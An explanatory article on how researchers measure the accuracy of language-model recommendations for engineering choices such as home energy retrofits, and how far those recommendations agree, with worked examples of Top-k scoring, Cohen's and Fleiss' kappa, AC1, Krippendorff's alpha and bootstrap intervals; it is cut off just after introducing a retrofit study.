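# Agreement and Accuracy of Language Model Recommendations in Engineering Decisions

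## Recommendations, reference answers and two kinds of agreement

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give advice on engineering decisions, such as which material suits a part or which energy improvements suit a house. Different models may give different advice on the same decision, and one model may change its advice when asked again. Researchers measure how far these recommendations agree. They also measure accuracy, which is how often the recommendations match an answer that researchers have some independent reason to treat as correct. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because models can agree and all be wrong.

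A hypothetical single-storey house of 150 square metres has a gas furnace and a thinly insulated attic. Its owner wants to cut the home's carbon dioxide emissions as far as possible and has a list of retrofit packages, each a bundle of improvements. In *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, Shu and Zhao (2025) tested language models with a list of sixteen such packages, five of which appear below. The costs apply the study's unit prices to this house and a 10-kilowatt heat pump, which moves heat indoors from the outside air or the ground.

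| Package | Heat pump | Air sealing and ceiling insulation | Electric dryer, stove and water heater | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard air-source | No | No | $5,100 |
| 10 | Ground-source | Yes | No | $11,000–16,000 |
| 13 | Very efficient air-source | Yes | Yes | $12,000–17,300 |
| 15 | Ground-source | Yes | Yes | $15,700–21,000 |
| 16 | None | Yes | No | $1,300–6,300 |

The owner describes the house to three models, gives each the full list, and asks which package would cut emissions most. Model A recommends package 13, Model B package 10 and Model C package 15. These are quite different jobs, since packages 10 and 15 involve boreholes in the garden and package 10 leaves the gas appliances in place.

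An engineer could simulate the house instead, but simulation needs technical inputs that few owners have. According to *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (2026), prediction models trained on simulation results give reliable numbers but also require expert-level inputs, while general-purpose language models accept ordinary language but give numbers that are not calibrated against building physics or retrofit costs.

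### Language models, sampling and runs

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. It repeats this until it produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start. For the owner's question, it contains the package list, the description of the house and the request for a recommendation.

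If the system always picked the likeliest token, the same model would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but Jurafsky and Martin note that text made this way is generic and often repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, picking each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 1, "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. The probability rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling almost always picks the likeliest token.

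Each token a model picks becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, so one different pick early on can lead to a different conclusion. For example, if a model starts its answer by estimating how much heat the house needs and writes a higher figure in one run than in another, it may rank the packages differently. Sampling alone can produce this variation, though there are other causes.

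A *run* is one complete answer from one model to one prompt, so asking again gives another run. *Can ChatGPT AI Replace or Contribute to Experts’ Diagnosis for Renovation Measures* (Hidalgo-Betanzos, Prol-Godoy et al., 2025) reports sixty runs about how to renovate one single-family house. The researchers asked ChatGPT a basic version of the question and two more detailed versions, ten times each, and later repeated the process with a newer version of ChatGPT.

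### Scoring a recommendation

The owner's question is a *recommendation task*, in which the model picks one option from a fixed list for a described case. The fixed list makes measurement much easier, because comparing two answers only requires checking whether they name the same package number. Hidalgo-Betanzos and colleagues asked an open question, so each run produced its own list of measures, and the researchers had to grade the answers on a five-step scale from low to high quality. Two open answers may share five measures and differ on four, and somebody then has to decide whether they give the same advice.

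Even so, the result depends on how finely the list divides the options. Shu and Zhao merged their sixteen packages into ten categories before scoring, because three of the five heat pumps differed only in their rated efficiency. A model that recommends package 12 and one that recommends package 13 disagree before the merger but agree after it. The examples here keep all sixteen packages separate.

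Scoring also needs a *reference ranking*, an ordering of the options from best to worst for the case in question. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* (2025), the journal version of the same study, ranks the packages twice for each house, once from the largest yearly reduction in carbon dioxide to the smallest and once from the shortest payback period to the longest. The payback period is the cost of the package divided by the yearly saving on energy bills. The two orders can differ a good deal, so a recommendation is right or wrong only relative to a stated goal. For example, a package that costs $12,000 and saves $600 a year pays for itself in twenty years. One that costs $3,000 and saves $250 a year takes twelve, so it ranks higher on payback although its yearly saving is less than half as large.

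*Top-k accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model's single recommendation is among the k best options of the reference ranking. Suppose that the ranking for the owner's house, by carbon dioxide, begins with packages 15, 13, 12, 10 and 14. Model C chose package 15, which is correct at Top-1, Top-3 and Top-5. Model A chose package 13, which is wrong at Top-1 but correct at Top-3 and Top-5. Model B chose package 10, which is in fourth place and so is correct only at Top-5. Here the model makes one guess and k is the number of answers that count as correct, whereas in machine learning the term also commonly refers to a model making k guesses and being counted as correct if any of them is right.

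The argument for accepting more than one answer is that several packages may be nearly as good as the best, so an owner who takes the runner-up may lose little. But a larger k also makes a random guess more likely to count as correct. With sixteen packages, that chance rises from 6% at Top-1 to 31% at Top-5.

### Where reference rankings come from

The carbon dioxide ranking in the retrofit study comes from simulation. Its data are from ResStock, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's model of the American housing stock, and *ResStock 2024.2 Release* (White, Present and colleagues, 2024) documents how the laboratory produced them. A program called EnergyPlus calculates a modelled home's energy use from its construction, equipment, occupants and weather, once for the home as it stands and once for each package. A package's effect is the difference between the two results. Each modelled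 home statistically represents about 252 real dwellings rather than one actual building. The top option in such a ranking is therefore the best one for a simulated house under the simulation's assumptions, which is good evidence about a similar real house but weaker than a measurement taken in one.

Simulated references can also contain plain mistakes. ResStock's *Issue Report*, a notice from the maintainers, describes one in this dataset. Three packages pair a heat pump with the existing fuel-burning system as backup. In 2.1% of the modelled homes, and 8.5% of those in New Jersey, these packages were not applied although the documentation states that they were, so the figures are the same as with no retrofit. A ranking made directly from these figures would show no savings from the three packages in those homes, and a model that recommended one of them would probably be marked wrong whatever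 the package's real merits.

A payback ranking requires a further calculation, which needs prices. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* used national average costs for every house, so the true order could be different where local labour is unusually expensive or cheap.

For many engineering choices, no simulation yields a single ranking, so researchers turn to expert judgment. Grandi and Jain (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, collected experts' material preferences for various product designs and compared the models' choices with them. *MSEval* (2024) is a test set for the same kind of decision, drawn from a survey of professionals in materials and design engineering. Chen, Darko and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models replace human experts?*, used a human expert benchmark to judge how well chatbots identify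 and rank the obstacles to retrofitting buildings. Experts disagree, so someone must choose how to combine the experts' opinions into a reference answer. A high score against that reference shows that a model resembles the experts, but whether the model is also right depends on how good the experts are at the task.

### Agreement with itself, with other models and with the reference

With several runs, several models and a reference ranking, "agreement" can refer to three different comparisons. The first is between two runs of the same model, and how often the answer stays the same is the model's *run-to-run consistency*. The second is between different models. The third is between a model and the reference, which measures accuracy. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study from outside engineering, keeps such comparisons separate. It had a language model recommend a political party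 to each of 6,022 survey respondents, prompted it a second time for all of them, and counted how many recommendations stayed the same. It separately compared both sets of recommendations with those of an expert model.

A good result on one comparison guarantees little about the others. A model that recommends package 15 for every house on every run is perfectly consistent from run to run, but it is right only about the houses for which package 15 is best. Three copies of that model would agree completely and be no more accurate than one. Perfect accuracy does guarantee agreement, because two models that both pick the single best package for a house have picked the same one.

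Reference answers are often missing, which tempts people to read agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) reviews methods for this situation that use a model's behaviour across repeated or slightly altered questions as a signal about its answers. These methods show how stable a recommendation is, but establishing that it is correct requires an independent criterion, which many real recommendations lack at the time of the decision.

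### The same choice, or the same cases right

Models can agree in two ways. *Selection agreement* means that they choose the same option, whether or not it is right. *Correctness agreement* means that they are right on the same cases and wrong on the same cases, whatever options they chose. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of correctness agreement, called error consistency, to compare image-recognition programs with people. Their method marks every answer as right or wrong, however many options there were, and counts two answers as matching if both are right or both are wrong.

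The invented results below extend the owner's problem to six houses, with the owner's own as House 1. The scoring is Top-1.

| House | Best package | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) | 15 (right) |
| 2 | 13 | 13 (right) | 13 (right) | 13 (right) |
| 3 | 10 | 10 (right) | 10 (right) | 15 (wrong) |
| 4 | 15 | 15 (right) | 15 (right) | 13 (wrong) |
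| 5 | 9 | 15 (wrong) | 13 (wrong) | 15 (wrong) |
| 6 | 12 | 15 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) | 12 (right) |

Each model is right about three houses out of six, so their accuracies are identical. Their agreement is not:

| Pair | Houses with the same choice | Houses with the same correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A and C | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| B and C | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Models A and B succeed and fail on the same houses, yet they recommend different packages for half of them. Models A and C mostly succeed on different houses, but they make a *shared error* on House 5, where both choose the same wrong package.

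If two models make the same choice for a house, they must also have the same correctness there, because the reference ranking for that house is fixed and one package cannot be both right and wrong. It follows that the plain share of cases with the same correctness is always at least as large as the share with the same choice, as it is in every row of the table. (The rule covers plain shares only; scores such as kappa, which subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, can break it.)

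Two models can agree in correctness without recommending the same package. On House 1, Models A and B recommend packages 13 and 10. Both are wrong, so the house counts towards their correctness agreement, although the owner would receive incompatible advice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a defect of error consistency, because two models that are always wrong count as perfectly consistent even if they never give the same answer. The two kinds of agreement coincide when a task has only two options, because only one answer is wrong, whereas a choice among sixteen packages has fifteen wrong answers.

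Unlike selection agreement, correctness agreement also depends on how strict the scoring is. For the owner's house, Models A and B are both wrong at Top-1 and Model C is right. At Top-3, using the ranking given earlier, Models A and C are right and Model B is wrong. At Top-5, all three are right, so they agree completely on correctness even though they still recommend different packages (13, 10 and 15).

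The more useful measure depends on who is using it. A researcher who wants to know whether two models have difficulty with the same houses needs correctness agreement. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making errors on the same cases is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy. A homeowner can check selection agreement by asking several models the same question and comparing their answers. Correctness agreement requires a reference ranking, and a homeowner who had one for their own house would not need to ask the models. Researchers can compute it only on test houses, and applying the result to a new house assumes that the new house is similar enough to the test houses.

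## Measuring agreement beyond chance with kappa

The share of houses for which two models choose the same package is their *raw agreement*. It is hard to interpret because two models will sometimes choose the same package even if their answers have nothing to do with the house. For example, suppose each model recommends package 15 for 95 houses in 100 and package 13 for the other five, which it picks at random. On average, both would recommend package 15 for 90.25% of the houses (0.95 × 0.95) and package 13 for 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they would agree on 90.5% of the houses without judging any of them individually. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, uses the same proportions to show that an observed agreement of 90% can be slightly worse than chance.

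Chance agreement also depends on the number of packages on the list. Two models that chose evenly and at random would agree on half of the houses if the list had two packages, but on only one house in sixteen with the full list of sixteen. A raw agreement of 50% is therefore no better than chance with two packages, but far better than chance with sixteen.

### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

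Kappa measures agreement after discounting the amount expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, for two people who sort the same material into categories. Statisticians call these people raters, and the calculation is the same when the raters are language models.

The derivation takes two steps. Complete agreement is 1, so the most that two raters can achieve above chance is 1 − chance. What they actually achieve above chance is observed − chance. Kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

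kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In an invented test, two models, D and E, choose between packages 13 and 15 for 100 houses.

| | Model E: package 15 | Model E: package 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D: package 15 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Model D: package 13 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
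| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The models agree on 45 + 25 = 70 houses, so observed agreement is 0.70. For *chance agreement*, Cohen's method keeps each model's own totals and assumes that the two models answer independently. Model D recommends package 15 for 70% of houses and Model E for 50%, so both would recommend it for 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of them. Both would recommend package 13 for 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, and

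kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains kappa through a hypothetical case in which one rater copies the other's answer with probability p and otherwise answers independently, with the same overall frequencies. The two agree on every copied case and on a chance share of the rest, so observed agreement is p + (1 − p) × chance. Putting this into the formula gives a kappa of exactly p. A kappa of 0.40 is therefore what would result if one model had copied 40% of the other's answers. The models would agree on more than 40% of houses, because some of their independent answers would also match. The example illustrates the scale of kappa and is not evidence that any copying took place.

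This interpretation is exact only if both raters use the options equally often, and Models D and E do not. Their unequal totals also limit kappa. Model D recommends package 15 for twenty more houses than Model E, so they must disagree on at least twenty houses, and kappa cannot exceed (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Unequal accuracies limit correctness agreement in the same way.

To measure correctness agreement, Geirhos and colleagues replace the choices in the formula with right-or-wrong marks. Chance agreement is then the probability that both raters are right plus the probability that both are wrong, assuming their errors are independent. For the six houses and three models in the earlier example, the two versions of Cohen's kappa are as follows.

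| Pair | Same choice | Selection kappa | Same correctness | Correctness kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 6 | 0.31 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 2 of 6 | −0.04 | 2 of 6 | −0.33 |
| B and C | 1 of 6 | −0.03 | 2 of 6 | −0.33 |

Models A and C match on two houses in selection and on two in correctness, but their kappa is higher for selection. Their choices range over four packages, so they would select the same package by chance on only 36% of houses, whereas two models that are each right half the time would match in correctness by chance on 50%. For Models B and C, the measure with the higher share of matches has the lower kappa.

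### Fleiss' kappa for a group of models

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups researchers usually turn to the coefficient that the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters*. It starts from a table of counts, which records how many raters chose each option in each case and leaves out which rater chose what. The choices of Models A, B and C for the six houses give this one:

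| House | Package 10 | Package 12 | Package 13 | Package 15 | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 of 18 |

Three models form three pairs per house, which gives 18 pairs across the six houses. Six of these pairs agree, so observed agreement is 6/18, or 0.333. Fleiss' method estimates chance agreement by pooling all the recommendations. Of the 18 recommendations, 4 are for package 10, 1 for package 12, 6 for package 13 and 7 for package 15. The probability that two independent draws from this pool match is (4/18)² + (1/18)² + (6/18)² + (7/18)² = 0.315. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.333 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.03. Agreement among the three models is barely above chance,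 even though Models A and B have a kappa of 0.31 as a pair.

The average of the three pairwise Cohen's kappas is 0.08, which differs from Fleiss' kappa because Fleiss' formula pools the models' recommendations to calculate chance agreement. The 100 houses of Models D and E show the effect more simply. Package 15 accounts for 70 + 50 = 120 of their 200 recommendations, a pooled share of 0.60. Chance agreement becomes 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 instead of 0.50, and kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.375. Artstein and Poesio show that pooled chance agreement is never lower than Cohen's, so for two raters Fleiss' kappa is never higher than Cohen's. Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that, despite the shared name, Fleiss' formula for two raters reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not to Cohen's kappa.

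Cohen's and Fleiss' methods treat systematic differences in raters' preferences differently. Model D, for example, recommends package 15 more often than Model E does. Cohen's method builds that difference into the chance term, while Fleiss' counts it in full as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the choice with an investor who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, which lowers a pooled coefficient such as Fleiss'. When they do agree, however, their shared recommendation deserves more confidence, which is a reason to prefer Cohen's method for judging the cases where raters agree. The difference between the methods seldom matters in large groups of raters. In a study with eighteen annotators, Artstein and Poesio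 found that pooled and individual frequencies gave the same result to within the third decimal place.

### Labels for kappa values

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. In their example, two neurologists sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans, which gives Cohen's kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch named ranges of kappa to discuss such figures consistently, but called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

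Later writers used roughly the same ranges with different labels. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a version by the statistician Douglas Altman. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, reproduce a stricter version that Mary McHugh suggested for health research in 2012.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh (boundaries differ by about 0.01) |
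|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – | – |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | None |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Strong; almost perfect above 0.90 |

A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on one scale and "moderate" on another. In content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories, they commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Artstein and Poesio report that Klaus Krippendorff, who suggested those thresholds, later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard.

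Dorfman and Valliant discuss a study in which firearms examiners judged the same sets of bullets twice without knowing it. The study concluded that the examiners' repeatability was high because observed agreement exceeded chance agreement. For bullets fired from different guns, the examiners' second verdict matched their first in 64.7% of comparisons, against 28.0% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.51, which Landis and Koch would label "moderate". Dorfman and Valliant argue that evidence used in criminal trials should reach at least 0.80. They also quote Cohen, who wrote in 1960 that knowing kappa to be above chance is "trivial" because people normally expect much more of a reliable measurement.

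How much agreement is enough depends on how serious a wrong decision would be, so no scale of kappa values can determine it. The scale's bands also don't account for how often each answer occurs, which can move kappa from one end of the scale to the other while raw agreement stays the same.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Two hypothetical pairs of models choose between packages 13 and 15 for 100 houses. The two models in each pair disagree on ten houses, five in each direction.

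| | Both choose 15 | Both choose 13 | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pair | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided pair | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Either pair of models would give an owner conflicting advice equally often. But kappa is high for the balanced pair and slightly negative for the lopsided one, because two models that nearly always recommend package 15 would agree about 90% of the time by chance alone. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

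It appears in a 2025 experiment with medical advice. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, used three small language models to label chatbot answers to questions from simulated mental-health patients. The models marked, yes or no, whether each answer suggested managing the symptoms at home, visiting a medical service, or seeking laboratory tests or a specialist. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.118. The results for two of the labels are very different from each other:

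| Pair of models | Manage at home: raw agreement | Kappa | Tests or specialist: raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31.1% | 0.000 | 97.6% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% | 0.000 | 96.2% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79.0% | 0.480 | 96.2% | 0.375 |

For managing at home, Llama labeled nearly every answer yes and the other two models did so far less often, so the models disagreed most of the time. For tests or a specialist, all three labeled nearly every answer no and rarely disagreed. Llama's kappas are zero in both columns. The average of 0.118 therefore combines two very different patterns and does not show the difference between them.

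Liu and colleagues take the low values in the last column to mean that the models do not agree on which few answers deserve a yes. Artstein and Poesio defend this kind of reading in general. They argue that reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, and that a rater who gives the common answer indiscriminately will often agree with others without showing this ability. They also show that when one option is rare and two raters use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare choices that the other rater also made. If two models each recommend package 13 for seven houses in 100 and coincide on four of them, that share is 4/7, or 0.57, and kappa is 0.54.

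This defence holds for a researcher who wants to know whether models can recognise the exceptional house, but models with a low kappa can still give good advice. If package 15 is the best choice for 95% of houses, two models that nearly always recommend it will be right nearly every time, yet may have a kappa near zero. The low value shows only that the test contained little evidence of agreement about the exceptions, perhaps because it contained few of them.

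### Raters that never change their answer

In the extreme case, one model recommends package 15 for every house. If another model recommends it for 80% of houses, the two agree on 80% of houses. The agreement expected by chance is also 80% (1.00 × 0.80), so Cohen's kappa is 0. Kappa would still be 0 if the second model recommended package 15 for 99% or 2% of houses, because observed and chance agreement are always equal when one model gives every house the same recommendation.

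Klein and colleagues prove the corresponding result for correctness agreement, that kappa is 0 if one rater is always right or always wrong, whatever the other rater's accuracy. The same effect occurs with human annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. It reports kappas of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant class.

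If both raters give the same single answer every time, chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Papers sometimes report this as zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 both for one attribute on which two raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and for another on which they agreed about all 14. The formula can give 0.00 for the first attribute, but complete agreement gives either 1 or an undefined result, so the second 0.00 is probably a placeholder.

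Fleiss' kappa behaves differently with constant raters, and the result can look stranger. In an invented group of six models, five always recommend package 15 and the sixth always recommends package 13. Six models form fifteen pairs. The five that recommend package 15 make up ten agreeing pairs, so 67% of pairs agree on every house. In the pooled answers, package 15 has a share of 5/6 and package 13 a share of 1/6, so chance agreement is 25/36 + 1/36 = 0.722, and

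kappa = (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.2

Other splits of six constant models lead to the same value:

| Fixed choices of the six models | Pairs that agree | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five choose one package, one another | 67% | 0.722 | −0.2 |
| Three choose one package, three another | 40% | 0.500 | −0.2 |
| All six choose different packages | 0% | 0.167 | −0.2 |

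Any n constant raters who do not all make the same choice have a Fleiss' kappa of exactly −1/(n − 1). Chance agreement is the probability that two draws from the pooled answers match, and it includes self-pairs, where both draws land on the same rater. Observed agreement includes only pairs of different raters. With constant raters, every house has the same split of answers as the pool, so the two terms differ only by the self-pairs. Removing these gives observed = (n × chance − 1) / (n − 1). Subtracting chance leaves −(1 − chance) / (n − 1), and dividing by 1 − chance gives −1/(n − 1).

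This is also the lowest value that Fleiss' kappa can take. When the split of answers varies from house to house, houses with a larger majority than the pool add more agreeing pairs than the others lose, so variation can only raise observed agreement above the level in the formula. The minimum is −1 for two raters, −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six, so −0.2 is mild for two models but the lowest possible value for six. Six models can reach this minimum even if their individual answers vary. If every house receives five votes for package 15 and one for package 13, kappa is −0.2 even if a different model dissents each time.

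If five of six models recommended package 15, an owner would reasonably call that broad agreement, and the raw agreement of 67% describes it better than the kappa of −0.2 does. The negative kappa reflects the fact that the models never agree more on one house than on another. A study that reports Fleiss' kappa for a group of models should therefore also give the raw agreement and each model's answer frequencies.

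### Gwet's AC1 and the number of options

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, to avoid the prevalence problem. It uses the same formula as kappa except for the chance term. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this term is calculated by multiplying each option's pooled share by one minus that share, adding the results and dividing by the number of options minus one. It is largest when raters use all options equally and shrinks towards zero as one option becomes dominant, the reverse of kappa's chance term.

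Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on real data. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports yes-or-no judgements in which annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for these answers is 0.411 and AC1 is 0.846. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the two statistics define chance agreement differently.

AC1 has its own weakness with long lists, because its chance term depends directly on the number of options. The table shows AC1 for the earlier invented examples, first with a list of two packages and then with the full list of sixteen. In both cases, the models choose only packages 13 and 15.

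| Example | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1, two packages listed | AC1, sixteen packages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pair | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lopsided pair | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Six constant models, split five to one | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With sixteen packages, AC1's chance term cannot exceed 1/16, so AC1 is almost the same as raw agreement, and adding packages that no model would choose raises the score. Artstein and Poesio criticise an older coefficient, S, because adding unused categories raises it too. AC1 is therefore most useful for describing how often models give the same advice when the list is short and one answer dominates, as when the question is whether a house should have a heat pump at all. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels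 to AC1, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa.

### Near misses and missing answers

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas treat all disagreements equally. A disagreement between packages 12 and 13, which differ only in the heat pump's rated efficiency, is treated the same as one between packages 13 and 16, only one of which has a heat pump. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version with partial credit. The researcher assigns each pair of options a distance, from 0 for identical options to 1 for the most serious disagreement, and kappa becomes 1 minus the ratio of the average observed distance to the average distance expected by chance.

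Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people label 100 utterances as statements, requests for information or checks. They disagree on twelve, and ordinary kappa is 0.801. Six of the disagreements are between a request and a check, and counting these as half as serious as the rest raises weighted kappa to 0.816. The effect can be larger when every disagreement is small. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters scored how easily people can access and deploy a model. Their scores differed by at most one level, and weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than unweighted kappa.

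The numbers on a package list are only labels, so the differences between them cannot serve as distances. Packages 15 and 16 are next to each other on the list but have almost nothing in common. Setting the distances takes engineering judgement, for example about how much the equipment, cost or building work would differ. Different distances produce different kappas from the same answers, so researchers should fix them before seeing the results. Merging similar options, as Shu and Zhao did, is a cruder way to account for similarity, since it gives full credit to some near misses and none to the others.

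Weighting does not solve the prevalence problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of legal reasoning, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, although the two annotators gave identical scores in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Most of the scores fell in one category, so the distance expected by chance was also tiny.

Krippendorff's alpha also works with distances and accepts any number of raters. When the options are unordered and no answers are missing, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples, which shrinks as the sample grows. For Models A, B and C on the six houses, alpha is 0.08 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.03. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated samples of 50 to 200 cases, where the true values of the two differed only in the fourth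 or fifth decimal place.

Alpha suits engineering recommendations that are ordered or numerical, such as a thickness of insulation, and that come from a whole group of models. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had three people score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and found Fleiss' kappa lower than alpha because raters often gave adjacent scores, which Fleiss' kappa counts as full disagreement.

The other advantage is that alpha can use cases with missing answers, as long as at least two raters answered. A language model may decline to choose or name a package that is not on the list, and Fleiss' kappa then requires dropping the whole house. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the ratings at random, Fleiss' kappa was wrong by 24% to 26% in all three of their scenarios, and alpha by less than 1%. Gaps in real data are probably more harmful than random ones. If a model declines mainly on difficult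 houses, the remaining answers over-represent the easier ones, and no coefficient can correct for that by itself.

### How precise a kappa is

A kappa calculated from 100 houses would differ with another 100 houses. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected errors in the formulas that researchers had used for these intervals. For Models D and E, which have a kappa of 0.40, the corrected formula gives an interval from roughly 0.24 to 0.56, so it is uncertain whether their agreement is "fair" or "moderate".

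A 1979 formula still widely used to calculate confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa is wrong for that purpose because it assumes that the raters have no agreement beyond chance. Gwet simulated seven raters with a true kappa of 0.56 and drew 100,000 samples of 50 cases each. Intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value in 55.8% of samples, compared with 94.9% for Gwet's replacement formula.

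The *bootstrap* avoids such formulas. A computer draws 100 houses at random from the 100 tested, with replacement, so some houses appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn house keeps the answers of all the models, which preserves the agreement between them. The computer calculates kappa for the new sample, then repeats the process, typically a thousand times or more. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these kappas. Zapf and colleagues tested this procedure in 81 simulated scenarios and found that its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

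Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to correctness agreement and found that kappa is much less precise than researchers assume in many published comparisons. In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 cases, which is as wide as one of Landis and Koch's bands. They then recalculated an influential comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people. The main conclusion, that people agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people, still held. But every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not establish most of the order. They recommend at least 1,000 cases per rater and an accuracy of around 75%, with an upper limit of 90%.

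The advice about accuracy comes from the constant-rater problem. If a model is wrong on only 3 of 100 houses, about one bootstrap sample in twenty will contain none of those three. In those samples the model appears perfect, and its correctness kappa with any other model is either 0 or undefined. This pulls the results down, and Klein and colleagues found that bootstrapped kappas fall below the true value when there are few cases and accuracy is very high or very low. The same can happen to selection agreement when a model almost always recommends one package.

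To test whether one pair of models agrees more than another, researchers should calculate the difference between the two kappas in each bootstrap sample and make an interval for that difference. Checking whether the two kappas' separate intervals overlap is a cruder test, because both pairs answered questions about the same houses, and an unusual set of houses may shift both kappas together. Language models also add a source of uncertainty that resampling the houses leaves out, because each answer comes from a single run and a second run on the same houses might produce a different kappa.

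## The home energy retrofit study

Researchers at Michigan State University published the retrofit study in two versions. Shu and Zhao posted a preprint in September 2025 with results for seven language models. The peer-reviewed version, *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making*, appeared in the journal *Buildings* that November and covers six models: Claude 3.7, ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2 and Grok 3. The researchers used the models as released, with no extra training on buildings.

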